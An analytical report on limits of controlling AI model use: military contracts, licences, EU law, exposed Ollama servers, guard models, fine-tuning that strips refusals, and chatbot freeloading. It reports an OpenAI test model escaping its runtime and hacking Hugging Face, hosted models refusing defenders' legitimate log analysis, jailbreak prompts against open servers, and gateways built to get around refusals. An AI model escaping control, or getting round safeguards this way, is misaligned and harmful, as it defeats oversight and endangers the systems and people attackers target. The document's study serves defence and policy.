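OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on edge devices. Cloud-only hosting does prevent some uses. A drone that loses its connection cannot keep using a model in a data centre, and whoever runs the model can cut off the drone's access. Bloomberg Government makes a similar point, but notes that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems.

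A model can contribute to an attack without running on the weapon. It might compare satellite images with intercepted messages and produce a list of targets, which an officer approves and another system sends to an aircraft. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran through Maven, a military data system made by Palantir. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover this use if people made the final decisions.

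By September, Maven's users had moved to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Vincent. OpenAI therefore now supplies a model for a system in which another company's cloud-hosted model reportedly proposed targets. Michael praised both replacements but did not say which tasks they perform, so this does not show that OpenAI's model also proposes targets.

OpenAI's contract would allow that kind of work, as long as the model does not "independently direct" the weapon where a rule requires human control. How much the human contributes is harder to regulate. An officer who spends an hour checking a proposed target exercises real judgement, but one who has ten seconds for each target may approve whatever the model suggests. OpenAI's classifiers would receive the same request and answer in both cases.

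A drone project shows how close a model's output can come to a weapon. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI joined a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI says this complies with its usage policy, and a person would still give the commands. The project predates the February agreement, so it illustrates what language models can do but isn't evidence of a breach.

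Department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and the Department decides what is appropriate. Cloud-only hosting therefore gives real protection against a weapon that runs the model on board, but much less against a chain of software and people that uses the model's advice.

### Remedies besides ending the contract

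OpenAI said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any other contract. Termination would come after the forbidden use, and OpenAI might not know about the breach.

The other legal remedies depend on the type of contract, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. The Department may instead have used an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. In that case, Tillipman explains, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches soldiers through another company's product, some of the limits may be in that company's contract. OpenAI also could not freely publish evidence of a breach that it found on a classified network.

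Because OpenAI controls the runtime, it could block one kind of request, tighten a classifier or suspend a group of users while keeping the rest of the service running. These measures, which a contract alone would not provide, work immediately and don't need a court. Tillipman accepts that this may make the safety stack the most meaningful protection in the agreement. But the parties have not said publicly which rule prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request.

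The Department could respond by using another model. xAI agreed in February to let the military use Grok in classified systems for "all lawful uses", and Maven's users already have it. The government might also try to compel the developer to cooperate. Amodei says the Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. According to the *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had withdrawn it before a replacement was ready.

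OpenAI's control therefore lasts only as long as the government tolerates it, but it still makes a breach harder to hide from OpenAI. A department bound only by contract can ignore a clause without telling anyone, whereas it would have to disguise the request, go to a competitor or confront OpenAI to get around a filter that OpenAI runs.

### Meta's Llama and the limits of a licence

Meta kept no such control over Llama, its family of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads Llama accepts a licence, and the licence's use policy prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions.

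Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but Meta had no account to suspend or filter to update. The evidence came from the researchers' own paper, so it doesn't show that the army put ChatBIT into service or gained much from it. Within days, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security, so whether a military use was banned now depended partly on who the user was.

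Meta could in principle sue over a breach, but the law gives a developer of downloadable models less protection than the licence's wording suggests. The developer first has to find out about the breach, and most users don't publish papers about what they have built. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so the developer may have no contract with someone who downloads an unofficial copy of the weights without seeing the licence.

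Copyright could fill this gap because it also binds people who never agreed to the contract. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated training process produces them and US copyright requires a human author. Even if it does, a use policy may be hard to enforce through copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another held that breaching a licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on using a model to plan an attack concerns what someone does with the model's answers, so a court might treat it as an ordinary contract term.

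If the developer wins, the remedy may be small. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to prove it had lost money. Its licence requires a user who breaks the terms to delete the model once Meta terminates the agreement, but Meta cannot check whether every copy is gone. A Chinese military institute can ignore an American court, and may have immunity as part of a foreign state. When the US government infringes copyright, the owner can generally seek money in a special federal court but cannot get a court order to stop the infringement.

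A use policy still has some effect. Banks, universities and large companies, which are the least likely to misuse a model, usually follow licences because their lawyers and customers expect it, and they are easy to find if they don't.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties that apply whatever a licence says. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must document it and give information to companies that build on it. Open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only for the modification. Under European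 Commission guidelines from 2025, even those duties generally apply only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rules are stricter for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one, becomes its provider. Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments negotiating agreements like OpenAI's would also have to rely on contracts and other laws.

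## Self-hosted models and optional filters: the survey of exposed Ollama servers

A downloaded model normally sends nothing back to its developer, so outsiders can rarely tell who is running one or why. But some deployers leave their servers open to the internet, where researchers can find them and list the installed models.

Many of these servers run Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer or a rented server. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that changing one setting opens it to everyone and that its local interface requires no login. Some owners probably expose their servers by accident. Ollama's own example for Docker, a common tool for running server software, makes the program reachable from other machines, and a rule in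 a widely used Linux firewall doesn't block that access.

### Counting the open servers

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026) is a survey of open Ollama servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of these servers at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries.

Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the servers only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and made up 76% of all sightings. The security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 open Ollama servers in its own scan on 10 November 2026. The two scans used different methods, so the lower number doesn't show a decline. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found a 63% increase over nine months in AI-related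 systems of all kinds exposed on the internet.

Large cloud providers' networks hosted 32% of the servers, telecom and home networks hosted another 32%, and the researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16%. A cloud company can disable a rented machine, but SentinelLABS points out that there may be no outsider with the authority to disable one on a home network.

The most common models were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the formats recorded, compressed or not, 72% were 4-bit, which means they store each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This compression, called quantisation, lets a model fit on an ordinary graphics card.

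About 48% of the servers advertised tool use, which means the model can call other software to run code, search files or contact another service. This makes an open server more dangerous, because a stranger might get the model to do these things as well as write text. But the model can't use tools until someone connects them, so the share of servers that could do these things is probably lower.

### What an open server proves

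At least 201 servers had standard "uncensored" system prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software puts before every request, and these told the model to ignore its safety rules.

The true number of such deployments must be higher, because the scans could record only prompts that a server returned when queried. Many deployers put the system prompt in a separate application, where a scan of Ollama wouldn't find it. The count also leaves out people who wrote their own prompts instead of using a standard template. Someone running a model whose refusals have already been trained out needs no such prompt. The survey also misses deployers who keep their servers private, as a competent criminal would.

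The count of 201 servers doesn't measure misuse either. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model may still refuse. The owner may be a novelist or a researcher. Strangers may have installed some of these prompts, since anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can create a model entry on it.

The same caution applies to all 175,108 addresses, because SentinelLABS recorded which models the servers offered but not what people asked them. A server counts as exposed even if a student chose the wrong setting or a company forgot a test machine. Home internet connections often change address, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once. Some open servers are decoys that security companies set up to study attackers.

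Rapid7 found signs that strangers had been on many of the servers. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%) had suspicious entries in their lists of models. The entries on 3,091 servers included markers that apparently record a successful visit, and 1,817 servers listed models that someone had loaded from a bare internet address. Another 55 had entries containing file paths, such as the path to a password file, though this doesn't prove that anyone read the files. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it couldn't tell whether the visitors had used them.

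### Putting a filter back

A deployer who wants the kind of filtering that hosted services provide has to build it. Deployers usually download a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and install a gateway in front of Ollama. The gateway sends each request to the guard, passes it to the main model if the guard classifies it as safe, and checks the answer before returning it to the user. The deployer also has to choose which categories to block, decide who reviews mistakes, and replace the guard when a better one comes out.

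A filter at the gateway protects the model only if every request has to pass through the gateway. If a company filters requests in its web application but leaves its Ollama server exposed to the internet, a stranger can contact Ollama directly and avoid the filter. The stranger can also load a different model onto the server, regardless of which one the owner installed.

Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family of guard models. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compared two versions of it with newer rivals, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and their own model. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts the guard catches):

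F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 100. The memory figures below are calculated at 4 bits per weight and exclude the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Guard model | Weights | Memory for weights | F1, English requests | F1, English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 76.2 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6 GB | 72.4 | 60.3 |
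| Qwen3Guard, small (strict setting) | 0.6 billion | 0.3 GB | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, large (strict setting) | 8 billion | 4 GB | 83.9 | 80.5 |
| OpenGuardrails | 14 billion | 7 GB | 87.1 | 88.5 |

Wang works for the company behind OpenGuardrails, so its lead calls for some caution. Much of its lead on answers comes from one of the four tests, where it scored 95.4 and no other model exceeded 71. Without that test, its average is 86.1, compared with 83.9 for the large Qwen3Guard. The comparison also dates from October 2025.

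Language can affect a guard model's performance more than the choice between the top models does. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, scored 93.9 on one test in English and 17.3 on the same test in Arabic. A clinic with Arabic-speaking patients could test it only in English and wrongly conclude that it would work for them.

A deployer also can't tell from an F1 score how many ordinary requests the guard will block. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, a guard with precision and recall of 84% each catches 84 of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 16 of the harmless ones. Everyday requests are usually easier to judge than test questions, so the real false-alarm rate should be lower, but the deployer has to measure it. Anthropic reduced its false-alarm rate to one in 2,000, but it had far more traffic to learn from than a small company has.

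OpenGuardrails lets the deployer adjust this balance. The guard's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and before choosing it, the model calculates a score z for each. The software turns the scores into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the scores are 1.0 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.38. A deployer who blocks everything above 0.3 would stop that text, and one who blocks only above 0.5 would let it through. A school might choose 0.3, and a crime-fiction publisher might choose 0.5.

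The delay was short in Wang and Li's tests, where 95% of checks finished within 0.27 seconds, but they don't name the hardware, and an office PC could be much slower. Quantisation made their guard 3.7 times faster and cut its memory use to less than a quarter, while keeping over 98% of its accuracy on the tests. The guard is free to download, so the cost depends on the hardware and the people who maintain it.

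### The cost for a small office

Suppose an accounting firm runs an 8-billion-parameter model for its staff and adds a guard model of the same size. The firm's figures are invented, but the delay figure comes from Wang and Li.

At 4 bits per weight, each model takes 4 GB plus 1.5 GB of working memory, so the two need 11 GB together. Both fit on a 12 GB graphics card, but an 8 GB card holds only one.

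A typical request is 500 tokens and the answer 300. The main model writes 40 tokens per second, so an answer takes 7.5 seconds. The guard's two checks, one on the request and one on the whole exchange, add 0.55 seconds, or about 7%. The guard processes more tokens than the main model (500 + 800 = 1,300, compared with 800), but it takes less time because it can read many tokens at once, while the main model has to write its answer one token at a time.

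Staff would be more likely to notice the delay before an answer starts to appear. Without a filter, the answer appears word by word almost immediately. If the guard has to approve the complete answer first, the user sees nothing for about eight seconds. The firm could check the answer in pieces, but then the user might see the start of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

At 1,000 requests a day, the checks take about nine minutes of computing and use about a cent's worth of electricity. If the firm's card is too small and it rents a second server at $0.50 an hour, it pays an extra $360 a month, which doubles its server bill. It could avoid that by using the small Qwen3Guard, which needs only 0.3 GB for its weights and scored 1.5 points lower than the large one on English requests. But Wang and Li report that guards with up to 4 billion parameters have more trouble with ambiguous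 or deliberately reworded text.

Staff time could cost more than either. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of requests and someone spends five minutes on each complaint, the firm loses 50 minutes a day.

### Careful, careless and malicious deployers

The accounting firm, a careful deployer, runs the guard because it wants to know if an employee asks for help with fraud or if a client's document contains hidden instructions meant to mislead the model. Its interests match the filter's purpose, as they would with a spam filter. Customers still have to trust the firm that the guard is running, unless they can verify it through the hardware.

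Careless deployers don't object to filters, but they never install one. Someone who follows a ten-minute guide to Ollama gets a working model, and the guide may not mention guard models or logins. The model's refusal training still works, but it is the only defence. Ollama's developers could help this group more than the developers of guard models can. If Ollama required a login and came with a small guard model switched on, careless deployers would have both without having to choose them.

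Better guard models help only deployers who want them, because a malicious deployer would switch off any filter under its control.

The survey can't show how large each group is. Most open servers probably belong to careless deployers, since careful ones require a login and malicious ones have good reason to hide. But other people can use a careless deployer's server for their own purposes.

### Evidence of misuse

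*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes what strangers do when they find an open server. Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection, put 14 decoy servers online in late October 2026, each imitating Ollama or one of two similar programs. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

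Most visitors were checking what the server was running. About three-quarters of the requests were for lists of models, version numbers or signs that the server was working. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to write something, and many of those requests were tests, such as riddles and questions about which model was really answering. Attempted jailbreaks came from only about 33 addresses. One prompt declared the model an "offensive security engine" with its safeguards off, and a related campaign tried to save a persona that never refuses as a new model on the server.

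These results suggest that visitors mainly want free computing power or something to resell. That is still theft, and the owner pays for it. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that some attackers have gone further, building an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

The security blog HackingPassion describes a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at 40% to 60% below normal prices. It attributes the computing power to hijacked servers, but that can't explain the access to closed models, because a home server has no copy of them. That access has to come through somebody's account, and Lenhard has traced other cheap resale to stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. Some buyers may not get the model they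 paid for. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers listing "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" or "claude-3-opus", which were probably small open models under false names.

Criminals also build services on models they run themselves. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lin and colleagues, who identified 212 malicious services on underground markets and public sites. Some used hosted models and others used uncensored open-weight ones. Of the services Lin's team could reach, 80 could write phishing emails. Tracing such an email to a model is difficult. Aremu and colleagues found in October 2026 that hidden markers meant to reveal misuse became unreliable when someone reworded the text or changed the model's weights.

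In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. Security testers originally built these frameworks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to the frameworks being widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

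These two sources call for different responses. An attacker with an open model controls the runtime, so the model's developer can't filter the requests. An attacker who buys resold access is using the developer's service through another person's account, so the developer's filters still apply. The developer can also close the account, although the reseller may have many more. The NCSC didn't publish how many attacks used each source, so its warning is good evidence that attackers use open models but doesn't show how often.

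The NCSC also played down the novelty of the attacks, which exploited only familiar weaknesses. The tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the current frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily. An organisation worried about criminals using open models therefore gains more from fixing its own weak points than from waiting for better control of the models.

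### The case for running your own model

Many deployers have good reasons to want the control that malicious ones abuse, most commonly privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a cloud company or worry about a developer changing its retention rules. This protects privacy only if the model runs on those machines. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, so requests to those models would be sent there.

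Open weights also benefit research. Scientists need the weights to study a model's internal activity or to test how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and most of the tampering experiments described earlier depended on open models. Despite its warnings, SentinelLABS accepts that open weights allow research, innovation and flexibility that hosted services can't match.

The third reason is that people defending computer systems need to examine the material attackers produce. The model-hosting company Hugging Face faced this need in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its production systems over a weekend and harvested credentials. According to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, investigators later traced the attack to an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in OpenAI's own runtime, where its safeguards had been deliberately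 removed.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff responding to the intrusion wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company.

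Cisco Talos uses the episode to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty" when they depend on hosted models, and says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face's own disclosure doesn't support the claim of a delay. Changing models must have taken some time, but the company doesn't mention a delay, and it says that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. noze's summary of the company's later report describes a different problem, which was that the monitoring system failed to raise the alerts' priority during the attack.

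Cisco Talos and Hugging Face also draw different conclusions. Talos wants organisations to control their own safeguards, or at least to have a fallback model that won't refuse. Hugging Face likewise recommends having a capable model tested and ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face's conclusion is more careful, since an attacker would send the same commands as a defender. A developer could instead give approved security teams a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but those teams would still depend on the developer's service during an emergency.

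Running a fallback model is expensive, and Cisco Talos warns that graphics processors can take months to obtain and that most security teams lack the specialists to run them. It suggests a cheaper setup, in which a gateway sends most work to a hosted model and passes only refused requests to a smaller model under the organisation's control. A careful deployer would use a similar gateway for a guard model, but this one is designed to get around refusals, and a criminal could build the same thing.

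Cisco Talos also argues that open models have nearly caught up with hosted ones in reasoning, so defenders give up little by switching to them. If so, the same is true for attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the remaining gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

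## Models tuned or distilled for one task: CodeLlama, DistilGPT2 and a restaurant chatbot

Task fine-tuning and distillation are meant to give a deployer a model with only the abilities it needs, such as diagnosis for a hospital. Companies try something similar by instructing a general model to discuss only their products. Neither approach reliably removes the model's other abilities, and fine-tuning can also weaken its refusals.

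### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning on example requests x with desired answers y adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the task loss:

L_task(θ) = −average of log P_θ(y | x)

P_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. An example adds 0.69 to the average if that probability is 0.5, and 0.11 if it is 0.9. If every example concerns diagnosis, the formula does not measure the model's ability to write code. Training can still change that ability as a side effect, because the same weights serve many tasks.

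Suppose two versions of the hospital's model both have a task loss of 0.50, and only one can still write code. (The figures in this example are invented.) The loss is the same for both, so training doesn't favour the version that can't. To change this, the developer would have to add a term that penalises coding ability:

L_total(θ) = L_task(θ) − λ × min(L_code(θ), 5)

L_code is high when the model predicts code badly, so subtracting it rewards bad predictions. λ sets how much this counts, and the cap of 5 stops training from lowering the total indefinitely by making the model worse at code. With λ = 0.1, a version with a code loss of 1 has a total of 0.40, while one with a code loss of 5 has a total of 0, so training favours the version that can't write code.

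Real tasks are harder to separate because, as Wang and colleagues point out, different tasks use some of the same neurons, the small computing units that make up a model's layers. Disabling the neurons that matter for a forbidden task can therefore damage a permitted one. Suppose that removing the coding ability raises the diagnosis loss from 0.50 to 0.80. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0.30 without the coding ability and 0.40 with it, so training removes the ability and the hospital gets worse diagnoses. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.55 and 0.45, so the ability stays. In this example, no value of λ removes the coding ability while keeping the diagnoses good.

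The developer also has to decide what to penalise. Penalising code requires examples of code, and penalising everything except diagnosis would require examples of every other task. A medical assistant needs to do arithmetic, read tables and follow multi-step instructions, and these skills help with programming too.

An average loss can also hide the cases that matter. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem with the common practice of adding a weighted safety loss during fine-tuning. It proposes limiting how often a model becomes less safe, instead of limiting only its average loss. In the hospital's case, a model might fail most programming questions and still write the one short script an attacker wants.

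### CodeLlama and DistilGPT2

Wang and colleagues looked at two existing models. CodeLlama is Meta's general model Llama 2 after further training on code. DistilGPT2 is a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2 made by distillation, and the researchers treated it as a story-writing model. Both kept much of their ability on other tasks, which someone could still misuse. The paper presents the scores in a chart and discusses them only in general terms, so they are better evidence that the abilities survived than of how much each declined.

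The choice of models also limits what the comparison can prove, because neither Meta nor Hugging Face was trying to remove abilities. Meta included some ordinary text in CodeLlama's training data to preserve its language skills, and Hugging Face distilled DistilGPT2 on general web text rather than on stories. The result is a reason not to rely on an ordinary single-purpose model as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a deliberate attempt to narrow a model's abilities would fail.

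Distillation on a single field can't keep the smaller model narrow if it already has general knowledge, and developers often start with one that does. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its large R1 model, so the new models started with everything the existing ones had learned in pretraining.

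### How harmless training weakens refusals

Refusals can be among the first things a model loses in fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that harmless datasets can cause this, as can the hostile examples that *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes later research in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to do the most damage.

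Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of books, for the harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score of 0.35 comes from the most damaging settings they found, so an unlucky deployer might see a score that high, but it is not a typical result.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with less data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers. They then had another language model judge its answers to a standard set of harmful requests, and tested its general knowledge on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%.

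| Harmless training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 training steps (five passes through the data in batches of 20). The model lost about a fifth of its MMLU score and most of its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly, with harmful answers rising from 7.3% to 63.6%. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, gave comparable results on both models.

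Extra refusal training before fine-tuning offered little protection. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on about 10,000 additional refusals, which reduced its harmful answers to zero. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of the harmful requests.

The LoRA run with 5,000 examples may be the most worrying for deployers because the harm is easy to miss. The model lost only about three points on MMLU but now answered nearly half of all harmful requests. A team that tested only its model's usefulness would notice if general knowledge fell to near guessing, but it could easily release this model without noticing the change in safety.

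*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites attacks in which each training example looks harmless but the whole set teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers therefore can't rely only on inspecting customers' examples one at a time.

### Why the refusals disappear so quickly

One explanation is that certain harmless examples push the weights in a direction that weakens refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training, using two selection methods. The rate of harmful answers was 52.7% with one method and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Most of the damage remained, so conflicting examples can't be the whole cause.

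*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Safety training also uses far less data than pretraining, so a model may drift back towards its earlier behaviour when training resumes.

Guo and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind, in which the fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request but this detection no longer leads to a refusal. At each layer, they compared the signal for words that begin a refusal with the signal for words that begin a helpful answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal was stronger.

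They also copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence of where the damage occurred than it seems, because a model calculates its next word directly from the final layer's activations. Copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

The repair experiments are more convincing. After the 100-example run, training on ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero, and after the 5,000-example run, 50 were enough. A model that had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests would probably need more examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it.

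### How much of the damage careful training avoids

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* describes a loss of safety as an inevitable result of making a model better at a task. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the loss to poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the model gave harmful answers to 16% of harmful requests. Adjusting the learning rate and the number of examples per weight update reduced this to about 5%, and the model still followed ordinary instructions about as well.

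They reduced the figure further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_average ← η × θ_average + (1 − η) × θ_new

Here η is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the average change more slowly. If η is 0.9, a weight that starts at 1 and jumps to 2 moves the average only to 1.1. The finished model uses the averaged weights, which stay closer to the original ones. The method needs no safety examples, so it suits a deployer who doesn't have any.

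The choice of dataset also mattered. Fine-tuning on samples from a third dataset, ORCA, led to harmful answers in at most 0.2% of cases, and the model followed instructions at least as well as after training on Dolly. Kim and colleagues don't fully explain the difference. ORCA was slightly more similar to a safety dataset than the others were, but the similarity was still very low.

The two teams' results conflict less than they first appear to. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that this rate kept the share of harmful answers high however long training continued, and that a lower rate reduced it. Guo and colleagues' figure of 75% is therefore probably due in part to their high learning rate. But they tested newer models, and in their LoRA runs refusals declined as the training data grew, even when general knowledge hardly changed.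 Kim and colleagues' percentages also come from a simple check that counts any answer containing a standard refusal phrase as safe, which would miss an answer that apologises and then helps.

A trade-off that exists in theory can be small in practice. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can use gentle training settings, mix in safety examples and repeat the refusal tests afterwards. Adding 10 or 50 safety examples takes almost no effort, so the main obstacle is that many deployers don't know they need them.

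### A restaurant chatbot as a coding tool

Most companies that want a single-purpose assistant write a system prompt telling a general model what to discuss and what to decline, rather than training their own model. This costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, but a deployer running a downloaded model can delete the prompt. On a company's own website, only the company can delete it, but visitors can try to prompt the model to ignore it.

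The restaurant chain Chipotle has a customer-service chatbot called Pepper, which takes orders. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, people noticed in March 2026 that it could also answer programming questions. Chipotle said a widely shared example was fake. A developer then released Chipotlai Max, a coding tool that used Pepper to get answers for free. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* reports that the project asked for help in doing the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Lowe's, Target and Starbucks.

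Chipotle soon changed its product to prevent this use. Gizmodo describes Pepper as based on Amelia, an automated conversation system from IPsoft, but doesn't explain what instructions Pepper had or what produced the code. The case therefore gives little information about system prompts.

An ordinary programming request to the restaurant chatbot is harmless but unauthorised, like the hospital clerk's spreadsheet macro, and the company pays for computing it meant for customers. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a free public chatbot for another purpose probably isn't a computer crime, and one compared it to taking too many cheese samples at Costco. A claim for breach of the website's terms might succeed, but the company would struggle to prove its losses. One of the lawyers thought publishing a guide for others carried more legal risk.

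The cost can become serious when people automate the requests. The web-hosting company Vercel has a chatbot that answers questions about its documentation. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the chatbot rose to about ten times the normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests per minute. Vercel estimates that this rate would have cost more than $10,000 a day, or about half a cent per request. That figure assumes the peak lasted all day, so the actual bill was probably lower. Vercel also sells the bot-detection service that it credits with stopping the traffic, so it has an interest in emphasising the threat.

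In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that enable this sort of reuse by turning free access to AI products into a service other programs can use. The projects drew on 64 AI services, and developers created 93% of the projects in 2026. The researchers could find terms for 62 of the services, and 58 of those explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

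These figures don't measure how many shop or restaurant chatbots people have misused. More than half of the projects used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, which are general assistants not built for a single task. The study also counted projects rather than requests, so it doesn't measure how much computing anyone took. It would have missed private projects, as well as older ones that their owners had deleted, and the missing older projects may make the growth in 2026 look larger than it was.

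### How well models stay on topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested system prompts more directly in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for medical scheduling, and tested them on 20 open-weight models. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it could and couldn't do, and gave examples of correct refusals.

Every assistant received 50 questions within its role and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite the unrelated questions so that they looked relevant to the assistant's job, without changing the answer required. An overall score combined A, the percentage of proper questions that the assistant accepted, with R, its average refusal rate on the plain and disguised off-topic questions:

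score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

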